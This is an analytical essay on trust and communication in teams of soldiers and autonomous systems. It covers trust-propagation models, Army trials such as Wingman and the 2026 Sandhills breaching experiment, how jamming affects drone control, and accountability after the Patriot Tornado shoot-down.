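Real crews don't keep every mental model equally up to date. *Assessing Communications of Humans and Autonomous Systems*, an article from the military communications association AFCEA, describes two four-person crews on a gunnery range at Fort Benning, Georgia. In the crew of soldiers, almost half the talk was between the commander and the gunner, and the commander and radar operator said nothing to each other. In the crew of Marines, the commander and gunner accounted for about 35 per cent of the talk, and the rest was spread more evenly. The soldiers scored better, but they also had more experience with the task, so the comparison can't show whether a narrow pattern of talk helps or whether practice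 makes wider talk unnecessary. A crew that relies on a few connections is also vulnerable if one of them fails.

Anthony Baker, the Army researcher who transcribed the crews' talk, found that most earlier research covered teams of two to four people with at most one autonomous system. A platoon may have 20 or 30 soldiers and several such systems.

### How a report changes trust

At the end of a search, a squad leader may have to rate a robot that only a corporal has worked with. The robot can't predict that rating from its own log, because the log doesn't contain what the corporal said. In *Enabling Team of Teams* (2023), Guo, Yang and Shi try to account for such reports with a trust inference and propagation model, which they first set out in *TIP* (2023). Kalluri calls the model the first mathematical framework for teams with several people and several robots.

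The model keeps the tally of good experience (α) and bad experience (β) that Guo and Yang used for one person and one robot, with trust equal to α ÷ (α + β). After a session of direct work, it adds a weight multiplied by the proportion of successes to α, and a weight multiplied by the proportion of failures to β. After a report, it adds:

weight × trust in the partner × gap between the partner's trust and one's own

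This amount is added to α if the partner trusts the robot more, and to β if the partner trusts it less. The weights can differ from person to person, and between good and bad news.

Suppose the squad leader starts with α = 6 and β = 4, so trust in the robot is 0.60. All the weights are 2, and the leader's trust in the corporal is 0.8.

- **The corporal reports trust of 0.9.** The model adds 2 × 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.48 to α, and trust becomes 6.48 ÷ 10.48 = 0.62.
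- **The leader sees the robot succeed nine times in ten.** The model adds 1.8 to α and 0.2 to β, and trust becomes 7.8 ÷ 12 = 0.65.

The report has less than half the effect of the session, although both have the same weight, mainly because the rule adds only the gap between the two ratings, while a session adds all of its successes and failures. Doubt about the corporal explains little of the difference, since the leader's trust would still have rounded to 0.62 if the leader had trusted the corporal completely.

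The rule also has an odd consequence when people agree. If the corporal had reported 0.60, the gap would be zero and nothing would change, even though a leader has good reason to hold a view more firmly after hearing that someone else reached it independently.

### Fifteen pairs and two drones

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones. Drone A was 90 per cent accurate and drone B 60 per cent. Each pair completed 15 sessions, with the drones randomly reassigned between sessions, and the partners shared their trust scores with each other. A person who had just worked with drone A therefore had only the partner's score as new evidence about drone B.

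The researchers compared their model with a version that ignored the reports. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the typical errors were:

| | With reports | Without reports | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 0.057 | 0.085 | 33 per cent |
| Drone B | 0.082 | 0.107 | 23 per cent |

Including the reports clearly improved the model. Without them, it treats trust in a drone as fixed while the person is working with the other one, but people's ratings evidently changed during that time. Part of the improvement may come from the fuller model's extra weights, because they give it more ways to match each person's ratings. The experiment also made sharing easy because it involved only two people and two drones, and the score always arrived.

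A later experiment casts some doubt on the role of trust in the partner. In *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025), 64 people worked in pairs of friends or strangers, again with two drones over 15 sessions. Trust passed between partners in both kinds of pair. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, so by the rule their reports should have had more effect, but the researchers found no significant difference.

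This doesn't refute the rule, because the rule predicts only a small difference. If friends trust each other at 0.9 and strangers at 0.7 (invented figures), the corporal's report would raise the leader's trust to 0.620 or 0.616 respectively. A gap that small would be hard to detect with 32 pairs, even if it grew over several sessions. For a robot estimating trust, knowing who has talked to whom may therefore be more useful than knowing how well they get on.

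In a team of four people and four robots, the model represents the people's trust in the robots and in one another, which accounts for 28 of the 56 mental models. It leaves out the robots' models of the people and of one another.

### What a single trust score leaves out

The model assumes that partners report their trust truthfully and that one number can express it. Even if a score of 0.9 is truthful, the squad leader can't tell from it why the corporal trusts the robot, for which task, or on whose evidence.

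The reason behind a trust score matters most when conditions change. The corporal may have watched the robot search ten open rooms, while the leader is about to send it into an office with glass partitions, where its heat-sensing camera can miss people. The leader could read the message "Missed nobody in ten open rooms. Never tried near glass" in about two and a half seconds, and it would stop them from applying the score to the office. A score can also combine very different judgements. A soldier who trusts the robot's battery readings at 0.9 and its reports about people at 0.1 might answer 0.5, which describes neither judgement.

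The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Suppose the leader has just watched the successful session and has trust of 0.65. A soldier who has never seen the robot and has no opinion of it reports 0.5. Under the rule, the leader's trust falls to 0.64. The soldier's ignorance has counted as evidence against the robot, because a score of 0.5 is the same whether it is based on no sessions or a hundred.

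Trust and distrust may not lie on one scale. Crowell, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle*, analysed questionnaires from seven soldiers who used automated aids in a vehicle simulator. Answers to positive statements, such as "I can trust the system", tended to rise and fall together, as did answers to negative statements about deception or suspicion. But the two sets were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.02. A soldier might trust a robot to find targets but also suspect it of hiding its faults, and a single score would merge these attitudes. Seven people are too few to establish this, and people sometimes answer negatively worded questions differently for reasons unrelated to trust.

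Soldiers will not always report their trust in a robot truthfully. A soldier who doesn't want to carry the robot's spare batteries has a reason to score it low, and one whose commander likes it has a reason to score it high. Interviews can reveal such motives. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams about how trust and distrust spread. A squad inside a building has no time for interviews, but it could hold them during training to learn what its members mean by their scores.

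### One observation, counted three times

The rule keeps no record of the observation behind a report, so the same observation can count repeatedly. Suppose the corporal works with the robot for one session, rates it at 0.9 and then moves to another robot. The corporal still sends the 0.9 after each of the next two sessions, because nothing has changed it. The leader starts at 0.60 and sees nothing directly:

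- After the first report: 6.48 ÷ 10.48 = 0.62
- After the second: 6.93 ÷ 10.93 = 0.63
- After the third: 7.36 ÷ 11.36 = 0.65

Three reports of one session have moved the leader's trust as far as watching a successful session would have. If the corporal kept sending the score, the leader's trust would gradually move towards 0.9 even if nobody saw the robot again. The same happens if two other soldiers hear the corporal's score and pass it on as their own. The leader then seems to have three witnesses, much as the Patriot operators treated two batteries with the same weakness as independent confirmation.

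This may describe people fairly, since they can find a claim more convincing each time they hear it. But it is a poor way to calibrate trust, because the repeated reports contain no new evidence about the robot.

Software could avoid the problem by sending the observation along with the score. In a team of eight, it takes 3 bits to identify the witness, 4 bits to identify one of 16 sessions and 4 bits to give the number of successes out of ten. The total of 11 bits is fewer than the simulated rescue agents described earlier needed to confirm a survivor's position. A handset that received "corporal, session 3, nine out of ten" by three routes could count it once. It could also distinguish a second witness's report from a repeat of the first, which it couldn't do from the trust score alone. Soldiers don't attach such labels when they talk, so the squad leader would still need to ask whether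 the speaker had seen the event firsthand.

### The Wingman crews

Army researchers have looked for ways to measure trust without asking people to rate it. The Wingman project built an armed robotic vehicle that a crew controls from a second vehicle. Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues tested possible measures of trust and cohesion (how closely a group holds together) in a simulator that ran the real vehicle's software. They describe this work in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2020), a separate report from the one on platoons.

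Pairs of West Point cadets controlled the robot. One managed its driving, and the other aimed its weapon and decided when to fire. A retired master gunner from the research team played the commander, and the simulator filled the other two crew positions. After five minutes of instruction and a practice run, each pair faced five engagements in which targets stayed visible for 100 seconds, then five with the standard 50 seconds. The final data came from 12 pairs.

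The average gunnery score was 61 out of 100 in the first exercise and 65 in the second, a difference that was not significant. A crew needs 70 to qualify. The average time from noticing a target to firing fell from 32 seconds to 20. Every pair did the easier exercise first, so practice may have offset the shorter time limit.

The cadets' ratings averaged 5.3 to 5.8 out of 7 on most questions about readiness, confidence and trust. Trust in the weapon's automation was lower, at 4.4 among those who fired it and 4.6 among those who drove. In the second exercise, crews that hit targets faster trusted that automation more (a correlation of −0.63 between time and trust). Schaefer and colleagues suggest that using the system well builds trust in it. Trust could also have made the crews quicker to use the system, or skilled players might have been both faster and more confident.

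The evidence for cohesion is weaker than it looks. The researchers treated positive correlations between questionnaire items as a sign of cohesion, but calculated them separately for gunners and drivers. The correlations therefore show that gunners who felt ready also tended to feel confident, not whether gunners agreed with their own drivers. The researchers also found no significant difference between the average ratings of gunners and drivers, but these averages can match even when partners disagree. If the gunner answers 7 and the driver 3 in one crew, and the gunner answers 3 and the driver 7 in another, both roles average 5. Comparing partners' answers within each crew would have been a better test.

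Cameras and wristbands added little that anyone could interpret with confidence. For example, drivers whose faces showed more disgust in the second exercise also reported feeling better. The researchers also trained software to tell from the wristband data whether a cadet was engaging a target. The best version used only the movement of the gunner's wrist along one axis. It was right 63 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50, so software like this is a long way from detecting whether a cadet trusts the robot.

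Kristin Schaefer-Lay, who led the study, says in a 2020 Army article that questionnaires don't explain "the whole trust picture" once a team grows beyond a pair. The article's headline, *Research suggests Soldiers, AI are trusting one another*, overstates the study, because the participants were cadets and nobody measured whether the AI trusted them.

### Soldiers who distrusted what they had not used

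Soldiers with real vehicles were much less trusting. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on a live-fire experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Four robot crews reached a qualifying score in 23 of 28 engagements. But on a scale from 1 to 7, drivers rated the robotic vehicle's trustworthiness at 1.6 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.5.

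The soldiers could score well while having little trust in the systems because they did many tasks by hand, so their scores reflected their skill with the equipment more than the quality of its automation. They also had good reason to be cautious, since the systems were still in development, the displays had technical faults, and safety rules limited how fast the vehicle could go when it drove itself. The cadets had faced none of these risks and answered different questions, so the gap between the two groups doesn't measure how much a given danger reduces trust.

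The gunners rated the vehicle's autonomous driving only 2.0 out of 7, although they had never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers, who rated it 1.4, may have influenced them. That would be an example of indirect experience affecting ratings outside the laboratory. But the crews controlled the robots from inside the same vehicles, so the gunners may instead have seen the driving system fail or noticed that their colleagues avoided it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to record what each gunner saw and heard before giving a rating.

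The source of the gunners' distrust affects the remedy. If they had seen the failures, a more reliable vehicle would gradually change their minds. If they had only heard about them, the driver's opinion would have to change first, or the gunners would need a turn at the controls.

### Trust in the team as a unit

"Team trust" can mean the average of the members' trust in one another, the pattern of who trusts whom, or each person's trust in the team as a whole. These can differ widely. In a team of eight, the average may be high even though the pattern shows that seven members, both people and machines, distrust the same robot. Everyone may still expect the team to succeed because it can work around that robot.

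An experiment funded by the US Army Research Laboratory measured trust in a robot separately from trust in the team. In each of 22 three-person teams, two people supervised simulated robotic vehicles in the video game Minecraft and the third coordinated them. In the third of six phases, one vehicle broke down and the other had to go and help it. Among operators in one of the two roles, average trust in their own vehicle fell from 6.1 to about 5.0 out of 7, while trust in the team stayed at about 6.5. Trust in the vehicles had recovered by the fifth phase.

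In 18 of the 22 teams, the vehicle that broke down belonged to the other operator. The operators who lost trust may have blamed their own vehicle for leaving its task to help, or trusted both robots less because one had failed. Their trust in the team stayed steady, which was reasonable because the team had dealt with the breakdown. But a commander who asked only about trust in the team would not have learned that several operators now doubted their robots.

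Huang and colleagues argue for measuring trust through what members do together, including who communicates with whom, because a team's performance depends on its interactions as well as on what each member thinks. They say their proposed measures still need testing. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* applies a similar principle to a search-and-rescue simulation in which a person works with two groups of autonomous agents. The researchers measure trust in each agent, each group and the whole team. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) aims to validate a questionnaire on trust in the whole team and to model how its score depends on trust in the members. Trust that spreads from one team to another has received less attention, according to *Trust Contagion in Team of Teams (ToT) for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025), although an army platoon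 always works alongside others.

Continuous measures would suit a busy crew better than questionnaires, but the evidence for them is limited. Crowell and colleagues compared about 300 variables, including heart rate, breathing, pupil size, brain signals and word choice, with the seven soldiers' trust ratings. Several correlated with trust, but with 300 variables, about 15 would pass the usual 5 per cent significance test by chance even if none were related to trust. The researchers treat the results as a first search for candidate measures and plan experiments that deliberately raise and lower trust.

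Crowell and colleagues dropped the statement "some people hold back relevant information in this team" from their questionnaire's combined cooperation score because it did not correlate with the other questions about cooperation. This makes the score more consistent, but in a team with a poor communication link, whether members pass on what they know may be the most important thing to ask, since a crew can be friendly and helpful and still leave its commander uninformed.

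### Using trust to assign robots to tasks

A commander with several people and robots has to decide who works with which robot and where. In *Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Obi, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested whether software makes better assignments when it accounts for trust. They compared a new model based on expectations with Guo and Yang's tally, two other existing models and a version without trust.

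In the new model, trust in a robot rises when it does better than expected and falls when it does worse. A mathematical curve limits how much one surprise can change trust, which also fades with time. A robot that performs exactly as expected earns no extra trust, however good it is, so a dependable robot could slowly lose trust. The software averages the trust of everyone on the team to get a single score for each robot.

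Obi and colleagues ran each model 100 times in simulated searches, with no real people involved. The table gives the percentage of tasks the teams completed.

| Team | New model | Without trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people, 2 robots | 35 | 35 |
| 5 people, 5 robots | 62 | 60 |
| 10 people, 10 robots | 82, level with Guo and Yang's model | lower than 82 |

Obi and colleagues conclude that trust becomes more useful as teams grow, but their experiments can't isolate the effect of team size. Every search had ten sites, whether there were four searchers or 20, so larger teams would have completed more tasks under any model. The terrain also changed with team size, from flat ground to dense obstacles. In the largest team, the new model finished tasks in an average of 48.99 seconds and the next-fastest model in 49.14. Obi and colleagues call this significantly quicker, but the times varied by about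 ten seconds from run to run. With 100 runs each, a difference of 0.15 seconds is far too small to distinguish from chance.

The approach also needs regular ratings, because the software asks people directly how much they trust each robot. If ten people each rate ten robots, every round produces 100 ratings and takes each person 50 seconds, at five seconds per rating. Many of those ratings would be for robots the person had never seen at work.

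Averaging a team's trust ratings gives people who have never seen the robot work as much influence as people who have. Suppose one soldier has watched a robot miss several people during searches and rates it at 0.2, while nine others, who have only read its specifications, rate it at 0.8. The average is 0.74, and software that relies on it may send the robot to search a building on its own. If the software weighted each rating by the number of searches the person had watched, the score would be 0.2. The nine others may also hear the average, take it as the team's considered view and report it as their own rating in the next round.

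## Soldiers, jamming and the 2026 trials at Fort Bragg

Soldiers need to work with a robot, not just read its specifications, before their trust ratings mean much. In August 2026, some soldiers worked with robots at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in an experiment called Project Sandhills 2.0. The robots were being tested for breaching, which means opening a lane through mines, wire and other obstacles, often under fire. Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026) quotes Colonel Jeff Burges, whose 20th Engineer Brigade managed the experiment, describing the old method as "a soldier running with a grapnel hook". Burges wants cheap machines to do this instead.

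### Several machines at one obstacle

*XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today's Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) gives the Army's account of the trial, which ran from 17 to 28 August. Soldiers drew routes on a digital map and sent self-driving Ford F-250 pickups along them to make the breach. One truck laid a line charge, a long tube of explosive slurry that blasts a path. Elsewhere on the range, small Bumblebee V2 drones took off one after another from a shipping container, and a crew from Safe Pro AI used algorithms to search aerial pictures for hidden mines.

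A turret called Edda, mounted on another pickup, protected the breaching vehicles from enemy drones. It tracked the drones by sound and sight and fired a 12-gauge shotgun, but only after a person authorised the shot. In *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*, Roaten explains that the engineers added this protection because small attack drones, which are common in Ukraine, could stop a breach by destroying the vehicles.

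Other units are also sending machines first. The commander of a 101st Airborne Division brigade told Welch (2026), in *Preparing for the future fight*, that the brigade had carried out a robotic breach at a training centre. In the U.S. Army's *101st Airborne Division tests next-gen drones*, the coordinator of another of the division's exercises describes using a machine to make first contact every time, including before any engineer went forward to breach.

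The soldiers who follow the machines still have to decide whether to enter the lane. A truck can report that its charge exploded, but an explosion may leave some mines intact, so engineers normally drive a plough or roller through afterwards. "Lane clear" could therefore mean that the charge went off, that the software detects no more mines or that a vehicle has driven through safely. A soldier who thinks a vehicle has driven through, when the message means that the charge went off, is making the same mistake as the squad leader who misunderstood "searched", but is more likely to die from it.

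Soldiers need to know how often whole lanes turn out to be safe, and a good detection rate can also give a false idea of this. As an invented example, suppose a lane contains ten mines and the software finds each with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. It would find all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so about four such lanes in ten would still contain an undetected mine. Misses may instead cluster, since a field often contains many mines of one type.

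### What the Army has not reported

Sandhills was meant partly to collect soldiers' feedback, but Allums reports none of it. The officers whom Allums and Axios quote helped organise such experiments, and they describe what the machines are for. Captain Denny Drummey, the project's operations officer, called the result a "fight-tonight" capability. Neither Allums nor Axios gives the number of runs, missed mines, false alarms or times a soldier had to take over, and neither describes any jamming.

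Axios' reporter saw the turret destroy two flying targets. A turret that hit only 22 per cent of its targets would still hit two out of two about one time in 20, so outsiders can't judge from this demonstration whether the soldiers should trust the turret. The turret would have to hit 29 targets in a row to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it hits at least nine in ten. The Army may have done enough runs to know whether it does.

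Even a full set of results might soon go out of date. Drummey values these systems partly because engineers can change them quickly. *I Saw Ukraine's Rapid Adaptation Cycle in Action* (Hoagland, 2026) describes how the daily need to survive makes Ukraine's defence industry and forces learn fast. But an update can change the behaviour that a soldier has learned to expect. If a truck used to stop and wait at a ditch and new software makes it drive around, a soldier standing beside the ditch needs to know before the next run.

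### Authorising a shot in seconds

The person who authorises the turret has a job similar to the Patriot crew's, but less time to do it. Suppose a drone flies at 25 metres per second, the turret detects it 200 metres away and the shotgun reaches 50 metres. The drone comes within range six seconds after detection and hits the truck two seconds later.

- A person who decides in three seconds can authorise the shot before the drone is in range.
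- If the picture takes two seconds to reach that person and the answer takes two to return, the decision arrives after seven seconds, leaving one second to fire.
- If several drones arrive together and each needs a separate three-second decision, the first two authorisations arrive in time but the third comes a second too late, even without any delay on the link.

The person could instead authorise the turret to shoot at anything that approaches during the next five minutes. That would solve the timing problem, but the turret would then work much like Patriot in automatic mode. In *'It's not science fiction'*, Barrett (2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, expects people to start inside the decision loop of counter-drone systems and end up outside it as trust grows. Hiatt also says that operators will press the button if they know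 the weapon works and won't use up their scarce interceptors. His company sells such weapons, but the point about ammunition is sound. An operator with few shots left may trust the turret completely and still hold fire, so a refusal to fire does not always indicate distrust.

### Enough machines to change how a brigade fights

Sandhills brought several machines to one obstacle. Dave Rowland, a retired Army colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, argued that the important change comes at a much larger scale. Their article was published on 29 September 2026 by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, and *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) summarises it. They argued that one more robot helps with one task, but enough robots doing enough different tasks can change how a whole brigade, a force of several thousand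 soldiers, fights.

Rowland and Hester argue that gathering troops in one place is dangerous because drones and other sensors can now watch a battlefield almost continuously, and long-range weapons can hit any large formation the sensors find. But a brigade has to concentrate its strength somewhere to break through. They therefore want autonomous systems to go ahead of the soldiers to find enemy positions, obstacles and usable routes. Other systems would jam or deceive the enemy, shoot down its drones, or carry supplies along exposed roads. Rowland had already written about supply in *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem* (Dibernardo and Rowland, 2026), an article about one brigade's experiment.

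Colonel Richard Bell, who commanded the 101st Airborne's 3rd brigade, calls one or two drones in a company a "niche capability" in the U.S. Army's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division*, but considers 20 one-way attack drones a day a new form of combat power. He estimates that a brigade in sustained combat would need 1,000 to 1,500 a week, or 143 to 214 a day, which is enough for seven to ten companies using 20 a day each.

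Nine pilots working eight-hour shifts could handle the 214 daily flights without autonomy if each flight lasts 20 minutes, since that adds up to about 71 hours of piloting. But a company that wants to launch all 20 drones at once needs 20 pilots, or software that does most of the flying. So the case for autonomy is strongest when many machines have to act at the same time, as in a breach.

That is also when communication is hardest. If 100 vehicles each send a 100-byte heartbeat every ten seconds, they use 8,000 bits per second, or 80 per cent of the 10-kilobit link in the earlier examples, which leaves little capacity for warnings, let alone pictures. The brigade would need faster local links, or vehicles that summarise the state of their group, although a problem with a single vehicle can be lost in a summary.

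The machines also have to interpret one another's messages correctly. At Sandhills, different companies supplied the trucks' self-driving system, the drones, the mine detection and the turret, and the Army connected the aerial systems, trucks and counter-drone defences through a single command system. *US Army hackathon sets backdrop for an AUSA focused on autonomy* (Ceder, 2026) describes a blunter approach, Operation Jailbreak, in which the Army asked companies to hack into each other's autonomous systems so the systems could communicate. This can let one company's truck receive a "clear" message from another company's system, but the engineers still have to agree on what "clear" means.

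A turret surrounded by friendly drones has the same identification problem as Patriot. If 1,000 to 1,500 friendly drones each pass a turret once a week and it mistakes one in 100 for an enemy (an invented rate), a person has to catch 10 to 15 mistakes a week, each within seconds. Shooting down a cheap friendly drone matters far less than shooting down a Tornado, so commanders could reasonably accept a looser firing rule for the shotgun, as long as helicopters stay well away.

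Bell wants the Army to treat drones like ammunition. Soldiers can't get to know a drone that flies once and explodes, so they have to base their trust on experience with other drones of the same model. That works only if they know which model and software version they are launching. Stassis (2026) reports in *US soldiers must train on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say* that the Army wants to make unmanned systems part of basic skills. Soldiers would need to practise launching a drone and recognising its usual failures, including those that look like success on a screen.

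### A new command and a short deadline

The Army is reorganising before it has answered many of these questions. On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered the creation of the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (FASCOM), according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. Telle also put one new office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. His memo gave no leader, location or starting date for FASCOM.

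Oliverio reports that FASCOM will bring autonomous systems into aviation, armour, artillery, logistics, engineering and training units. The Army's priorities to buy and field by fiscal year 2028 include systems for breaching, autonomous fires, reconnaissance, combat vehicles, resupply by watercraft, and crewed and uncrewed vehicles working together. That fiscal year begins in October 2027, only a year after the memo. By comparison, the two commanders in the OFFSET swarm trials had worked on their system for about four years before the final exercise.

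In Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026), Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, compares the Army's task with that of Coco's delivery robots and concludes that "surely your Army can figure this out". The comparison is fair for the driving, but a delivery robot that loses its connection can wait on the pavement, and nobody is trying to jam, destroy or misdirect it.

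Oliverio warns that the Army's own research shows why fielding such systems will be difficult. Vance (2026), in *Army Research Lab Demos AI & Soldier-Autonomous Teaming*, reports that the Army Research Laboratory displayed some of its current work on 27 August, including ways for soldiers to direct teams of air and ground robots. The laboratory is thus still researching how soldiers should direct these mixed teams, while the Army plans to field some in a year or two.

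One part of the reorganisation could directly improve soldiers' mental models. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* describes an acquisition office with three teams, each tied to a particular division. An engineer who regularly works with one division is more likely to hear about new faults and to tell soldiers about known ones, which nobody did with Patriot's misclassified tracks.

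### How jamming moves decisions into the machine

Jamming is continuous on the battlefield in Ukraine. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Dynamic Support Relationships* reports that both sides have electronic attack capabilities in all their combat brigades and protection against such attacks down to platoon level. Interference with satellite navigation is widespread, and jamming also causes radio "fratricide", in which an army's jammers disrupt its own radios. Some frequencies always remain usable, so a unit that can find them may keep a link, though it may be too slow for video.

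Jamming affects an attack drone most as it nears its target. Radio signals in open space weaken with the square of the distance. Suppose the operator is ten kilometres from the target, a jammer sits beside the target, and both transmit at equal power:

- Halfway there, the drone receives the operator and the jammer equally strongly.
- One kilometre from the target, the jammer is (9 ÷ 1)² = 81 times as strong.
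- At 100 metres, it is (9.9 ÷ 0.1)² = about 9,800 times as strong.

Radios can filter out some interference, and hills and buildings affect signal strength, but the operator's control is weakest when the drone has to hit its target. Designers can automate the last decisions, so that the operator picks a target while the link works and software on the drone then follows it with the camera. The same software can help when satellite navigation fails, by comparing the ground below with stored pictures. Alternatively, the operator can steer the drone through a thin optical fibre that unreels behind it. Jammers can't affect the fibre, so the operator keeps control, but the fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

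The two directions of a radio link can fail separately. A jammer beside the target can block commands to the drone while its video still reaches the operator, ten kilometres away. If the drone drops behind trees, the video may go first. The operator's position depends on what is left:

| What still gets through | What the operator can see | What the operator can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Video and commands | The target and its surroundings | The attack, up to the last moments |
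| Video only | A mistake as it happens | Nothing |
| Commands only | Nothing | The attack, without knowing whether to |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing |

A drone that flies at 20 metres per second and loses its control link 500 metres from its target spends 25 seconds beyond anyone's control, long enough for an ambulance to stop beside the target or for soldiers to surrender. The Modern War Institute describes an assault near Kharkiv in which a Ukrainian brigade sent only machines against a fortified Russian position. Drones attacked first, and a robot carrying explosives broke through the defences. When another robot approached, the Russians surrendered to it. Such a surrender can save lives only if a person recognises it and holds back the next robot, which requires a two-way link, or if the robot recognises it without help.

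Designers therefore have to choose in advance what a machine does when it loses contact. Breaking off an attack preserves the operator's authority but lets an enemy with a jammer stop every drone, while continuing keeps the drone's military value but removes the operator's chance to change course. In breaching, a truck that stops in the lane also blocks everyone behind it. Through its breaching programme, the Army is seeking vehicles that work under enemy fire and out of the operator's sight, with an assessment planned for early 2027, Oliverio reports. A sensible rule for such a truck might be to keep driving without contact but never to detonate its charge without a fresh order, since soldiers may have moved closer in the meantime.

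Moving the decision into the machine also changes what the operator has to predict. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contrasts Patriot's written rules, which engineers can trace, with machine-learning systems, whose behaviour cannot be reliably predicted outside their training conditions. An operator may have watched the tracking software follow tanks across dry fields for weeks and still have little idea how it will handle snow. But the contrast matters less to an operator with seconds to decide. Engineers could trace why Patriot mislabelled the Tornado, but the crew could not do so before firing.

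Accounts of successful attacks also don't establish how reliable these systems are. A drone that vanishes from the screen may have hit its target, lost it or crashed, and unless another drone is watching, its operator may never learn which. People also write about successful robot assaults more readily than failed ones. To calibrate operators' trust, a unit would need to record the result of every launch, along with the state of the link and the software version.

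### Trust on a questionnaire and trust in the field

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who studies military attitudes to AI, surveyed officers at the Army War College in Pennsylvania and the Naval War College in Rhode Island, the group from which the military draws its future generals and admirals. The officers' trust in AI-enhanced weapons depended on the level of decision-making at which the military would use them and on the kind of oversight. Officers could also support adopting a technology they did not trust.

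An officer can have good reasons for both of the seemingly inconsistent answers in that last finding. An officer who doubts an autonomous drone may still want it because an enemy will have one, or because the alternative is to send a soldier. The drivers at Fort Carson likewise used a robotic vehicle they hardly trusted.

Stated trust is useful evidence of what officers might buy, approve or resist, but weaker evidence of what a sergeant will do at a minefield. People answering a general question about oversight aren't under pressure to respond within three seconds, and war college students are unlikely to be the ones pressing the turret's button.

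Counting how often soldiers follow a machine is not enough either, because the count doesn't separate right recommendations from wrong ones. Suppose a turret makes 100 recommendations to fire, ten of them wrong, and the soldier authorises 95. That rate would look like healthy trust in a summary, but with only five refusals, at least five of the ten wrong shots went ahead. A better measure is how often people refuse the wrong recommendations without also refusing the right ones. Sandhills could have measured this for the turret by mixing friendly drones with hostile targets and recording each decision. For the breach, the measure would be whether soldiers checked a lane before entering it, and whether they checked dangerous lanes more often than safe ones.

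### Practising with drone wingmen

Pilots face the same problem with Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), jet-powered drones that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. In July 2026 Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, argued that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust between operators and these drones.

Simulation is particularly useful for teaching pilots about rare faults. If a drone makes a dangerous turn on one flight in 200, a pilot who flies with it 50 times has only a 22 per cent chance of seeing the turn (1 − 0.995⁵⁰). The 78 per cent of such pilots who never saw it would trust the drone too much. An instructor with a simulator can show every pilot the fault in one morning, then cut the link, delay the drone's messages and let the pilot practise again. The pilots also have to learn how rare the fault is, because somebody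 who has seen ten dangerous turns in one morning may otherwise refuse to fly near the drone.

A simulator can reproduce only the faults its designers know about. A commander who had trained only with the trouble-free virtual vehicles of the OFFSET trials, for example, would have expected too much of the real ones. Kendall's pairing of simulations with exercises is important because real flights can expose faults that instructors then add to the simulator.

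*USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) reported in September that the Air Force planned to take its fighter drones into a large exercise for the first time, at Emerald Flag. The Army continued its own trials in Germany in November with a live-fire demonstration that combined drone strikes, ground robots and existing missiles (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). Organisers of such events could ask soldiers and pilots to predict what each machine will do before it acts, then compare the predictions with the results to find which mistaken expectations to correct in the next simulation.

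## Who answers when an autonomous system makes an error

Exercises will not reveal every mistaken expectation before a machine kills someone in error. Afterwards, people want an explanation and a correction, and sometimes compensation or punishment. Different people may have to provide these. After the loss of the Tornado, several institutions explained what had gone wrong and corrected some of it, but nobody took the blame.

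### No charges over the Tornado

Nobody had faced charges or discipline when US Central Command cleared the Patriot crew of negligence in May 2004, according to American Forces Press Service.

Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the same position. The finding that the crew was not negligent is easy to defend by that standard, because another crew with the same display and training would probably also have fired. But the finding only compares the crew's actions with the rules they were following. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder, which leaves open who should answer for the classification criteria, the training and the missing communications link.

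| Candidate | What they knew or could have found out | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | The track's label, its flight path and its silence | Whether to fire |
| Commanders | The battery had no direct link to its headquarters | Whether the battery operated without one, and with what authority to fire |
| Airspace planners | The return route and the positions of the batteries | The route, and checks on identification equipment after take-off |
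| Developers and testers | Patriot had misclassified tracks in tests | The criteria, the display and the warnings to users |
| The two states | Patriot units had aimed at friendly aircraft in exercises | Training, funding and the decision to use the system |

The operators had the most control over the shot but knew the least about the system's faults. The developers and testers, who knew about those faults, had no part in the decision to fire. Paul Scharre of CNAS notes that people were "in the loop" for both Patriot shoot-downs in 2003 but did not understand how the system worked. When many people contribute to a harm, each can point to someone who contributed more. This difficulty is usually called the problem of many hands, a name the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave it in 1980.

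The US Army later changed Patriot's software, training and firing controls, taking responsibility for preventing future accidents without establishing who should have prevented this one. There is a case for that, because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide what they know, and aviation safety investigators often keep their work separate from disciplinary proceedings. But if nobody has to answer for leaving a known fault uncorrected, officials with limited money and time have less reason to correct it.

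### The responsibility gap

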